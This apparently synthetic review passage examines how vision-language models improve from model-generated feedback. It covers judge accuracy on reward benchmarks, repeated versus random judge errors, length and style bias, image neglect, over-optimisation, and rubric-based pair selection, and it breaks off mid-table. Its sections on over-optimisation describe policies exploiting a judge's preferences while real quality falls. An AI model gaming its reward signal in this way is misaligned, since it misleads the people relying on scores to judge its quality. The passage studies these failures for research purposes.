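The two findings are compatible because one measures improvement relative to the starting score and the other relative to the starting number of errors. A model that goes from 50 to 55 out of 100 has raised its score by 10 per cent and removed 10 per cent of its errors. A model that goes from 80 to 84 has raised its score by only 5 per cent but removed 20 per cent of its errors. A stronger model can therefore be better at correcting itself and still show a smaller gain on a benchmark.

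LLaVA 1.5, VILA and OmniLMM date from 2023 and early 2024, and current models are far stronger. If the trend Song and colleagues found extends to images, self-judging should remove a larger share of a current model's errors, but the remaining errors would also be harder to detect. On factual questions, the trivia results give no reason to expect a gain at any model size.

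## What limits improvement from model-generated feedback?

Feedback from a model helps only where the policy sometimes gives a good answer and the judge prefers that answer to the bad ones. If the judge keeps preferring a bad answer, further rounds make that answer more common. Repeated errors therefore do more harm than random ones. In figures from April 2026, leading judges chose the better answer in roughly 65 to 90 per cent of benchmark pairs. These scores do not show which errors repeat, and they are only a rough guide to how much a policy will improve.

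### The case against self-improvement

In 2025, *MM-RLHF* argued that broad self-improvement was "currently unrealistic" for small vision-language models, mainly those with fewer than 7 billion parameters. The paper used the term for any cycle in which a model samples answers, a reward model ranks them and the first model trains on the result, even if the reward model is separate. The evidence came from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which learned less from its own ranked answers than from experts' rankings of stronger models' answers.

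The team's first reason was that a small model may not generate any good answers. In conversation, at least one of several samples is usually reasonable, but on some hard multiple-choice questions all eight samples were wrong, and sometimes they were identical.

A model with a 20 per cent chance of answering correctly will, in eight attempts, produce at least one right answer 83 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent chance, this falls to 34 per cent, and with a 1 per cent chance to 8 per cent. Eight random guesses among four options would all be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Eight identical wrong answers therefore suggest that the model is consistently mistaken and that a few more samples would not help much.

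Newer small models run into this problem less often. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking failed all four attempts on about 7 per cent of a collection of 1.8 million problems. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses those 123,000 problems as its training set.

Small models can also learn from their own answers to hard questions if the judge is reliable. In *Residual Visual Credit Optimization* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 52.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, most of them testing mathematics or reasoning. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, raised this to 59.2 per cent, and the paper's own method raised it to 66.8. GRPO samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing about correctness from a group that is entirely wrong. The largest gain was on MMMU-Pro, from 33.7 to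 55.4 per cent, although that was the second-lowest starting score. These results weaken the first reason considerably. But the rewards were based on known answers, so the results do not show that a model acting as judge would have recognised the correct answers.

The second reason *MM-RLHF* gives is that the judges' training data was too narrow. Most multimodal reward models had been trained on datasets such as VLFeedback and LLaVA-RLHF, which consist largely of conversations about natural images, so they gave poor guidance on charts and mathematics.

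Judges have since become much better at mathematics. On the mathematics pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, *DT2IT-MRM* lists LLaVA-Critic at 53.5 per cent, the MM-RLHF reward model at 58.4 and its own reward model at 87.0. However, part of that improvement came from outside information, because GPT-5.2 could see the reference answer to each question when it scored answers for the new model's training data. The new model gets only 52.6 per cent on coding, barely better than guessing, which the team attributes to a lack of code in its training pairs. The *MM-RLHF* team was therefore right that judges need training data from the tasks they judge, although mathematics is no longer a good example of the failure.

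### Why repeated errors set a ceiling

The earlier example of ideal training started with a model that answered correctly 20 per cent of the time. Each round multiplied the odds of a correct answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so accuracy reached 99 per cent after three rounds.

Suppose instead that the judge always prefers the wrong answer on a quarter of the prompts. On those prompts, each round divides the odds by $e^2$. If $q$ is the share of prompts on which the judge is right and $o$ is the starting odds, average accuracy after $M$ rounds is

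$$A_M = q\,\frac{o\,e^{2M}}{1+o\,e^{2M}} + (1-q)\,\frac{o\,e^{-2M}}{1+o\,e^{-2M}}.$$

As $M$ grows, the first fraction approaches one and the second approaches zero, so accuracy approaches $q$, which is 75 per cent here. The last column of the table shows the same judge applied to a stronger model.

| | Prompts the judge gets right | Prompts the judge gets wrong | Average | Average for a model that starts at 80% |
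|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Round one | 65% | 3% | 49.5% | 81.3% |
| Round two | 93% | 0.5% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| Round three | 99% | 0.1% | 74.3% | 75.2% |

A judge that helps a weaker model can make a stronger one worse. The weaker model improves in every round but never passes 75 per cent. The stronger model improves slightly in the first round and then gets worse, because it loses more on the prompts the judge gets wrong than it can still gain on the others.

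Random errors have a very different effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a judge prefers one answer to another with probability $p$, ideal DPO multiplies the odds between them by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, training on the preferences of a judge that picks the right answer 73 per cent of the time on every prompt multiplies the model's odds of answering correctly by about 7.4 each round. With enough pairs for the judge's random errors to average out, the model reaches 99 per cent accuracy after three rounds. The persistently mistaken judge would score slightly higher on a benchmark, at 75 per cent, but only its errors limit the accuracy the model can reach.

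Real judges make both kinds of error, and repeated comparisons like LLaVA-Critic's reduce only the random ones.

An experiment in *DT2IT-MRM* suggests that a judge's usefulness can depend on the model it judges. The experiment used reward models to choose the best of four answers, without any training. Skywork-VL Reward, an open reward model, raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's MM-Vet score from 46.2 to 51.9 but lowered the stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 57.8 to 54.9. The paper's own reward model added 10.0 points to LLaVA-OneVision's score but only 0.9 to Qwen2.5-VL's. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Qwen2.5-VL's drop amounts to about six answers, and sampling at a high temperature may have made all four candidates worse than its usual answer.

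### How accurate are judges now?

In their rubric study, Yu and colleagues call judge quality the main bottleneck for methods that use a model to score answers. Three benchmarks test judges on pairs of answers where the better one is known, so guessing would be right about half the time.

- VL-RewardBench has 1,247 pairs, of which 749 test hallucination, 317 reasoning and 181 general questions.
- Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 publicly released pairs and also covers knowledge, safety and coding.
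- MM-RLHF-RewardBench is the set of 170 pairs held out from the *MM-RLHF* data.

Most recent figures for these benchmarks come from *DT2IT-MRM*, the rubric study and two other papers from April 2026. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VL-MDR, a reward model that predicts which of 21 criteria matter for a question and combines its scores on the top three. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads all the candidate answers together and scores them in one pass.

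| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DT2IT-MRM*, 8B | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| *You Only Judge Once*, 4B | 82.2% | 73.2% | 92.4% |
| VL-MDR, 7B | 73.1% | 69.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 81.9% | – |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 74.4% | 82.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% | 88.8% | – |
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% | 71.8% |

Small specialised judges match or beat most of the large general models on the first and third benchmarks, while the large models released in 2026 lead on the second. Yu and colleagues mark Gemini's scores as possibly contaminated because the model may have seen the test data in training. The VL-RewardBench scores for GPT-5 and the 4B reward model are averages that weight the benchmark's three categories equally. Averaged the same way, *DT2IT-MRM*'s reward model scores 77.0 per cent instead of 83.5.

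Some judges score highly partly because their training data overlaps with the benchmark. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's pairs overlap with the RLAIF-V training set. On those pairs, judges trained on RLAIF-V scored 80 per cent, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for models not trained on it. On the other 921 pairs, their lead disappeared. The overlap may have raised the scores of Jin and colleagues' reward model, which trained on 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V and reached 94 per cent on hallucination but only 60 per cent on reasoning. *DT2IT-MRM* also used RLAIF-V but removed samples that overlapped with its benchmarks.

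The order of the answers can distort scores too. Published scores for the judge R1-Reward were 71, 82 and 81 per cent on the three benchmarks, but *DT2IT-MRM* found that the original evaluation had always shown the better answer first. In the paper's own tests, R1-Reward scored 47, 53 and 48 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Part of the drop may have come from R1-Reward often repeating itself until the program could not extract a verdict.

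Iterative DPO also requires more of a judge than these benchmarks do, because answers from one model are often about equally good and the judge must recognise ties. In Jin and colleagues' tests on image questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose correctly 76 per cent of the time when one answer was always better, but 64 per cent when it also had to recognise ties.

Picking the best of several answers is even harder. On 240 image questions from Yang and colleagues, their reward model picked the best of four answers 62.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 did so 87.1 per cent of the time, although GPT-5 had written some of the candidates. On video questions, both were right only about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

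The answers used to test judges may also be too short. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that video answers in two earlier benchmarks average 133 and 104 tokens. Its own answers include the model's reasoning and average 1,143 tokens, so a judge has many more chances to miss an error.

### Judges do best on familiar data

The MM-RLHF reward model was 85 per cent accurate on its own benchmark but 50 per cent accurate on VL-RewardBench. In *MM-RLHF*'s tests, LLaVA-Critic, which was trained on different data, was only 35 to 45 per cent accurate on MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

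LLaVA-Critic's figures are less reliable than they look. On the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues report a score of 53.5 per cent for the critic, *DT2IT-MRM* reports 74.1 and Yang and colleagues report 77.6. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 35 suggests that the test counted ties or unreadable verdicts as errors. In the *MM-RLHF* team's test, LLaVA-OneVision-7B without critic training scored 24 per cent. Differences in prompts and in how each team extracted the verdicts could therefore explain much of the critic's apparent weakness.

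A cleaner comparison comes from *DT2IT-MRM*, which trained reward models on different preference datasets and tested each on all three benchmarks.

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 pairs | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 pairs | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 pairs | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% |

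The datasets' order on VL-RewardBench is the reverse of their order on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. RLAIF-V consists of pairs about hallucination, which also make up 60 per cent of VL-RewardBench, and some of its score there may come from the overlapping pairs. Dataset size does not explain the pattern, since the smallest dataset produced both the highest and the lowest score in the table.

Iterative DPO depends on how accurately the feedback model ranks the policy's own answers to the training questions. Checking its rankings against a few hundred human comparisons of those answers would be more informative than a high score on any of the three benchmarks.

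### Does benchmark accuracy predict training gains?

Chen and colleagues compared seven judges by evaluating models trained on their preferences. The judges ranked answers to questions from the LLaVA-RLHF dataset, and the researchers used DPO to train LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the resulting pairs. The VL-RewardBench scores in this table weight the three categories equally.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | LLaVA-Wilder | MMHal-Bench |
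|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 90.3 | 54.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 44.0% | 100.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 3.9 |
| MM-RLHF reward model | 51.0% | 101.4 | 67.1 | 76.2 | 4.1 |
| UnifiedReward | 66.6% | 101.4 | 67.8 | 75.0 | 4.0 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 68.6% | 101.6 | 67.9 | 77.0 | 4.1 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 68.8% | 101.9 | 68.2 | 77.6 | 4.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 71.8% | 101.8 | 68.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
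| VL-MDR | 71.8% | 101.9 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 4.2 |

More accurate judges tend to produce only slightly better models. The MM-RLHF reward model scores close to chance on VL-RewardBench, yet training on its rankings achieved 83 to 96 per cent of VL-MDR's gain on each test. The largest gap is between LLaVA-Critic and the others on LLaVA-Wilder. However, all four of LLaVA-Critic's scores match those Xiong and colleagues published after three rounds, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them instead of repeating the experiment.

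The link is probably weak partly because the tests cover different skills. The training questions and three of the four final tests are mainly about conversation, while most of VL-RewardBench is about hallucination. A judge that misses an invented object can still recognise a complete, well-organised answer.

*DT2IT-MRM* ran a similar experiment with a single stage of DPO, and the most accurate judge again produced the best model. Its own reward model added 12.4 points on LLaVA-Wilder, compared with 3.5 for IXC-2.5-Reward and 2.2 for Skywork-VL Reward. Yet Skywork scores higher than IXC on both VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. Skywork's rankings added only 1.9 points on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, compared with 11.6 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments used the same kind of policy, so the training procedure, the grading or both must have made a large difference.

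Accuracy and training gains were more closely linked in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which used a reinforcement learning method, GRPO, instead of DPO. They trained two reward models on the same data, one that read all the answers together and one that scored each answer separately. The joint model averaged 64.8 per cent over six judging benchmarks, and the separate model averaged 54.0. When used to train Molmo2-4B, the joint model raised the WildVision win rate by 5.6 points and the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score by 4.6. The separate model raised the first by 1.2 and lowered the second by 0.8. GRPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so noise in their size may do more harm than it would in DPO.

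### When the judge neglects the image

The recurring error most specific to vision-language models is a preference for plausible text over text that matches the picture. Kitchens usually have ovens, for example, so an answer that mentions an oven may seem convincing even if the picture does not show one. A model that judges its own answers is especially likely to miss such errors because the same expectations shape both the answer and the judgement.

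Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ISR-DPO*, studied this problem in video. Their 7-billion-parameter model had already gone through DPO on existing preference data. In each later round it answered 17,000 questions about videos twice, chose the better answer to each and trained on its choices. They compared ordinary self-judging with a version that makes its choices in two steps:

1. The model writes a detailed description of the video, using its description from the previous round as a starting point.
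2. It reads the description together with the video, the question and the two answers, and chooses the better answer.

The model writes the description itself, so the description adds no outside information. It probably helps by making the model write down what is in the video before comparing the answers. If the model misreads the video, the description can repeat the mistake.

With the description, the model's choices agreed with human preferences 75 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for ordinary self-judging, which omits it. The effect on the trained model was much smaller. After nine rounds, its accuracy on seven sets of video questions was 0.3 to 2.3 points higher than with ordinary self-judging. Ordinary self-judging still raised average accuracy across the seven sets by 5.4 points from the first round to the ninth, about four-fifths of the 6.8-point gain with descriptions.

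Accuracy also depended on how the model updated its description of the video. When it wrote a new description each round without seeing the previous one, accuracy was lower than with ordinary self-judging on two of the seven sets. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the new descriptions shifted attention between different parts of the video.

Even with an accurate judge, DPO can teach a model to ignore the image. If chosen answers tend to use different wording from rejected ones, the model can reduce its loss by learning the wording alone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found that DPO worked about as well when they removed the images from the training pairs. Their remedy adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

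$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m', t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m', t)}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the question, $m$ is the original image and $m'$ is a version with much of its content missing. The wording is identical on both sides, so the policy can reduce this loss only by making the answer depend more on the image. This helps the policy use the image, but it cannot correct a judge's choice of the wrong answer.

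### Preference for length and style

A slight preference for longer answers can have a large effect after several rounds. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for random errors implies that each ideal round multiplies the odds of a long answer by $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$. A model that starts by writing long answers half the time would write them 69 per cent of the time after one round, 84 per cent after two and 92 per cent after three.

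Ahn and colleagues found that with ordinary self-judging, the chosen answers became longer over the rounds, and later answers added details unrelated to the question or the video. Judging with a description kept answers shorter. When GPT-4 compared the final models' answers with the correct ones, it chose the shorter answers more often on every benchmark. The description thus seems to have reduced both the preference for length and the neglect of the video.

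Much of the improvement that appears to come from a reward model can come from length. *AutoRule* (2025) cites an experiment in which text models trained by reinforcement learning for length alone performed about as well as those trained with a learned reward model. In the earlier VLFeedback experiment, always choosing the longest answer worked much worse than using GPT-4V's ratings, so length does not fully explain the improvement in multimodal models.

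People also tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this preference from them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that many researchers now use evaluations that control for length for this reason. If the judge used in training and the final grader both favour length, longer answers will look like an improvement at every stage. RLAIF-V removes the most obvious length signal from its training data by balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers.

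A judge can also learn to prefer the style of the models that usually win. *DT2IT-MRM* mostly avoids this by taking all the answers to a question from one model. If all the answers are good, the same model writes a worse one from a noisy version of the image. If they are all bad, a randomly chosen commercial model writes a better one using the reference answer. Pairs that include a commercial model's answer still mix two styles, but using several commercial models prevents any one style from always winning.

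*DT2IT-MRM* also reduced the effect of answer order. GPT-5.2 scored the answers together and then one at a time, and a pair stayed in the data only if both sets of scores gave the same order. Removing the other pairs cut the data from 405,000 to 337,000 pairs but raised the resulting reward model's accuracy from 76.9 to 78.7 per cent over the three benchmarks.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training a model so far towards a judge's preferences that its real quality levels off or falls. For example, the model that started at 80 per cent in the earlier table gave answers that matched the judge's preferences better in every round, but its accuracy peaked after the first.

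DPO is vulnerable to overoptimisation even though it uses no separate reward model during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained text models with DPO and two related methods. As the models moved further from their reference model, quality rose and then fell, often before they had finished one pass through the data.

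One limit is that DPO directly controls only the probabilities of the answers in its pairs. When training makes both answers in a pair less likely, the lost probability may shift to answers that no judge has rated. New samples in the next round can expose this problem, but only if the judge recognises that the new answers are bad.

Image generation shows the same gap between scores and quality. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes training in which reward scores rise while people find the images worse. Stopping early limits the damage but does not remove the cause. The paper also finds that the highest reward a model can reach varies from prompt to prompt, whereas earlier methods push every prompt towards the same target. A single stopping point may therefore be too late for some prompts and too early for others.

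*CriticHack* (2026) tests visual reward models by using them to train robots in simulation, where the simulator records whether the robot succeeded. One reward model had a hidden weakness in the subset of cases that training made more common. A judge can therefore have high average accuracy but make more errors as training proceeds. The tasks and training methods differ from those of iterative DPO, but the same problem would arise if a policy drifted towards answers its judge misjudges.

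There is less direct evidence for vision-language models. The 7B model's MM-Vet score fell during LLaVA-Critic's first round, which could be an example, though other explanations are possible. However, Ahn and colleagues' model kept improving for nine rounds, far more than the three or four in most multimodal studies. Its average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose by 5.5 points from round one to round five and by another 1.3 points by round nine. These tests mainly check whether an answer matches the correct one, so they may miss some of the irrelevant or invented details in longer answers.

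The judge that supplies the training pairs cannot reliably detect over-optimisation, because its scores can keep rising while the model's outputs get worse. A separate check after each round could use questions with known answers, a count of hallucinations and a small set of human comparisons between the new model and the previous one. With 200 human comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent is about 3.5 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal a large decline, but detecting the small changes typical of a third or fourth round would require many more comparisons.

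## Do checkable answers and written rubrics make better pairs?

Pairs of right and wrong answers greatly improved InternVL2-8B's reasoning in 2024. In 2026, the same kind of pairs made a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, worse on three tests, while pairs selected with written checklists made it slightly better. The known answers and most of the checklists' content come from outside the model being trained, so neither result is self-improvement in the strict sense.

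### Pairing right answers with wrong ones

When a question has a known solution, the policy can answer it many times and a program can compare each final answer with the solution. Answers that match are used as chosen responses, and the rest as rejected ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built much of their MMPR dataset this way. For questions without a single right answer, they cut a model's answer in half, had the model finish it without seeing the image, and used the result as the rejected response and the original answer as the chosen one.

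They trained on these pairs with mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The quality loss treats each answer separately, pushing the chosen answer's log-ratio above a threshold and the rejected answer's below it. The last term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ weight the terms.

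InternVL2-8B's score rose from 58.3 to 67.0 on MathVista and from 59.3 to 79.2 on M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning. The training data included questions from M3CoT's training set, which probably explains part of the larger gain on that test.

After training with DPO alone, the grading program could not parse 16.4 per cent of answers, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 per cent when the loss included supervised fine-tuning. One possible reason is the shift of probability towards unrated answers, described earlier.

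A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Suppose a model works out a four-option question properly 20 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses. It will be right 40 per cent of the time, and half of its right answers will be guesses. A pair that uses one of those guesses as the preferred response rewards reasoning no better than the reasoning it rejects. Careful reasoning with a slip in the last line is also marked wrong, just as nonsense would be.

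### A checklist for each question

Yu and colleagues designed their rubric method, rDPO, to capture what a final answer leaves out. Frontier models write a separate checklist for each image and question. Each criterion has a reference fact and a weight from 1 to 3. Essential criteria cover what the question asks for, and additional ones cover supporting facts or intermediate steps.

Several models independently draft a checklist, and a further prompt merges the drafts, keeping the items that most of them share. If a dataset has trustworthy human answers, the models receive the answer and confirm that it meets every essential criterion. If the answers are unreliable or missing, the models work without them.

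A smaller judge then gives each of the policy's answers 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. It does this three times, and the method takes the median. With $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ for the credit it earns, the total score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k.$$

One of the paper's examples asks which architect designed the historic house in a picture. The first answer names Bridgeman. The second identifies the house as Blenheim Palace, credits Sir John Vanbrugh and mentions its Baroque style.

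| Criterion | Type | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Blenheim Palace | Essential | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Names Sir John Vanbrugh | Essential | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions Nicholas Hawksmoor, who also worked on it | Additional | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the English Baroque style | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0 | 7 |

RLAIF-V's claim checks do not detect omissions. A rubric does, because it lists what an answer should contain, but an invented detail lowers the score only if it contradicts an item on the list. Yu and colleagues do not test the trained model on the usual hallucination benchmarks, where this weakness would be most likely to appear.

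### Do rubrics make the judge more accurate?

Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as a judge with a plain prompt, with an instruction to reason first, and with a rubric. The figures are the percentages of pairs it judged correctly, excluding ties.

| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Reasoning first | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.82 | 72.49 | 82.06 |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.52 | 60.22 | 73.54 |
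| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.74 | 70.20 | 69.13 |
| VisionArena | 74.08 | 72.17 | 75.50 |
| WildVision | 72.50 | 70.83 | 73.92 |
| Average | 71.73 | 69.18 | 74.83 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the first two benchmarks, where many questions have definite answers. On the two sets of votes from real users, VisionArena and WildVision, the gain is 1.4 points, or 17 pairs out of 1,200. Rubrics seem to help most when the better answer is the more accurate one, and much less when people choose by taste.

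With rubrics, the judge nearly matches GPT-5.4's average of 74.91. This doesn't show that the two are equally good at interpreting images, because the smaller judge had reference facts written by frontier models, while GPT-5.4 had no rubric. For the slightly larger Qwen3-VL-32B, rubrics raised the average from 73.90 to 75.05 and reasoning before judging raised it to 74.45, so most of the rubrics' advantage disappears for that model.

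The judge still makes mistakes when it has a rubric. In an example about whether a door is open, one answer omits a door that the checklist mentions, but the judge gives the answer half credit. Taking the median of three attempts removes such an error only if the judge does not repeat it.

### Which answers can form a pair

Five rules decide which of the scored answers rDPO uses:

1. The chosen answer must earn full credit on the essential criteria, with at most one half-credit. It must not get stuck repeating itself or mix languages.
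2. The rejected answer must earn nothing on at least one essential criterion, or half credit on at least two.
3. The chosen answer's total must be higher by a fixed amount, which was 5 in the tests of these rules.
4. Each question supplies at most four pairs, those with the widest gaps.
5. No answer appears in more than two pairs.

The second rule protects short answers. In another example, the question is how many planes are visible. "Three planes are visible" scores 3 points, and an answer that also names each plane scores 6. The two answers cannot form a pair because the short answer meets the only essential criterion.

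This protection depends on the checklist. The question about the house asks only for the architect, but the checklist also makes the building's name essential. An answer that said only "Sir John Vanbrugh" would score 3 and a complete answer 8. The gap is 5, so the rules would allow a correct answer to be the rejected one.

Removing the essential criteria rules lowered the trained model's score on the team's own benchmark from 61.01 to 58.36, and removing the limit on reusing answers lowered it to 59.34. Choosing valid pairs at random, instead of those with the widest gaps, lowered it only to 60.76. Excluding doubtful pairs therefore seems more important than finding the most extreme ones, although each figure comes from a single trained model.

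### Correctness against rubrics on the same model

The study's most useful experiment keeps the source of the answers fixed. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered each training question 32 times, with questions drawn from AI2D (diagrams), ChartQA (charts) and M3CoT. One version of the model trained on pairs sorted by whether the final answer was correct, and another on pairs sorted by rubric.

| Training | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT | Average |
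|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
| Correctness pairs | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Rubric pairs | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

The same model wrote all the answers, so the gap of almost seven points cannot be due to a stronger model writing the answers for one method. This is a fairer test of the two judges than most comparisons between human and AI feedback. But it does not completely isolate the effect of scoring. The rubric method also discards more pairs and limits how often each answer appears, so the two training sets may differ in size and in which questions they cover.

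The damage from correctness pairs is large and appears on all three tests. The 1.55-point gain from rubrics is less certain without repeated runs.

### Why did correctness pairs help one model and harm another?

The loss may partly explain the damage. Yu and colleagues' method allows for a supervised term, but they set its weight to zero for both versions in this comparison. Wang, Chen and colleagues had already found that DPO alone could leave a model producing unreadable answers, which would lower its score on every test. But the rubric version used the same loss and was not damaged, so the loss could have caused the damage only in combination with the other version's pairs.

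The correctness pairs may have contained responses that were right but badly written. A program that checks only the final answer accepts a chosen response that rambles or switches language halfway through, while the rubric rules exclude it. Supervised fine-tuning might have limited the harm, though it would also have trained the model to imitate the bad responses. In Yu and colleagues' other experiments, the supervised term usually lowered scores, but it helped with tasks such as counting, where the original model tended to state the total before it had counted.

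The strength of the starting model may also matter. InternVL2-8B began at 59.3 on M3CoT and Qwen3-VL at 77.0, so InternVL2-8B had more room to improve. That would explain a smaller gain for Qwen3-VL, but not a loss.

Errors in the answer key could turn a small gain into a loss. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and each of those 20 produces a pair that rejects the correct answer. If a weaker model gives both right and wrong answers to 600 of the other questions, the 20 reversed pairs make up about 3 per cent of its total. If a stronger model gives both to only 80, they make up 20 per cent. Rubrics would avoid this problem only where they do not rely on the same key.

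Lucky guesses are a less convincing explanation, because a weaker model guesses more often and should have suffered at least as much.

Two further runs would help settle whether correctness itself is a bad signal. One would train Qwen3-VL on the correctness pairs with the full MPO loss. The other would apply rDPO's filters for repetition, mixed languages and reuse to the correctness pairs, while still using only the final answer to decide which response is better. Until then, the two results together are a reason for caution about the whole recipe, but they don't show that the correctness signal is at fault.

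### Where the new information comes from

Yu and colleagues describe rDPO as self-improvement. The policy writes all the answers, and the judge appears to be the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, so the method would be close to ordinary self-judging without the rubrics. But the rubrics contain facts about each image supplied by frontier models, and some of their content comes from human answers.

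That outside information affects only the ranking. The trained model is never shown the checklist, and every chosen answer is one it wrote itself. If none of its 32 attempts credits Vanbrugh, training on the rubric's rankings cannot teach it to do so. If one attempt does, the judge can use the rubric to pick it out, even without prior knowledge of Vanbrugh. The rubric thus removes half of the obstacle that Song and colleagues found with trivia, namely the judge's own lack of knowledge.

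A known answer supplies much less information than a rubric. For a question with four options, it only identifies the right one, while a rubric can list the values to read from a chart and the steps between them. Rubric pairs may be better because of this extra content rather than the checklist format. To find out, researchers could have the policy write its own rubrics, or give the judge the full reference facts without dividing them into criteria. An improvement would count as self-improvement only if the policy had written the rubrics itself.

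The team built a pool of 300,000 questions with rubrics, choosing questions on which four existing models disagreed. The outside help that went into this pool can at least be reused, because a new policy needs new answers and scores but not new rubrics.

### From rounds of DPO to online reinforcement learning

A correctness check or a rubric produces a number for every answer, and forming pairs throws most of those numbers away. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the earlier reasoning experiments, uses all of them. Each of the $G$ answers in a group gets an advantage,

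$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If two of eight answers are correct and correctness earns 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model then writes new answers for the next update, whereas iterative DPO waits until the next round. Yu and colleagues name GRPO with rubric scores as the natural next step for their own method.

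Some open model families already combine stored pairs with online training. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, start with MPO on answers collected in advance and then switch to GSPO, a relative of GRPO. GSPO limits each update using the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged per token:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

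If the log-probability of a 100-token answer rises by 2, the answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely, but $s_i$ rises only to $e^{0.02}$, or about 1.02. GSPO stops rewarding further change once $s_i$ leaves a narrow band around 1. InternVL3.5's version has no reference model.

The team argues for this order because training on stored answers takes much less compute than online training but cannot improve the model as far. A model already trained with MPO also writes better answers for the online stage and needs fewer steps there. Different models can share the stored answers, which reduces sampling but makes the answers off-policy for most of the family. InternVL3.5 improves on its predecessor's reasoning by up to 16 per cent, but it also has newer language models and more training data, so the figure does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

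The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then text-only training in which smaller models learn from a stronger one, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks. Such pipelines still use feedback from models. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model that also handles audio, Qwen3 evaluates answers on general tasks and Qwen2.5-VL evaluates those that depend on an image.

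### Training a critic that can also answer

Preference labels can serve as checkable answers. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took the 40,000 pairs from LLaVA-Critic's training data and removed GPT's written reasons and criteria. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about which answer was better and state a verdict. Matching the label accounted for 90 per cent of the reward, and following the required format accounted for the other 10.

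The model improved at both judging and answering, although its training did not include answering questions. The paper's reported average gain of 5.7 per cent is relative; the average score rose 3.1 points, from 54.3 to 57.4. That average includes two benchmarks that test judging. The next table separates these from the 22 that test answering, with the untrained model's answering average recalculated from its individual scores.

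| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answering | Judging |
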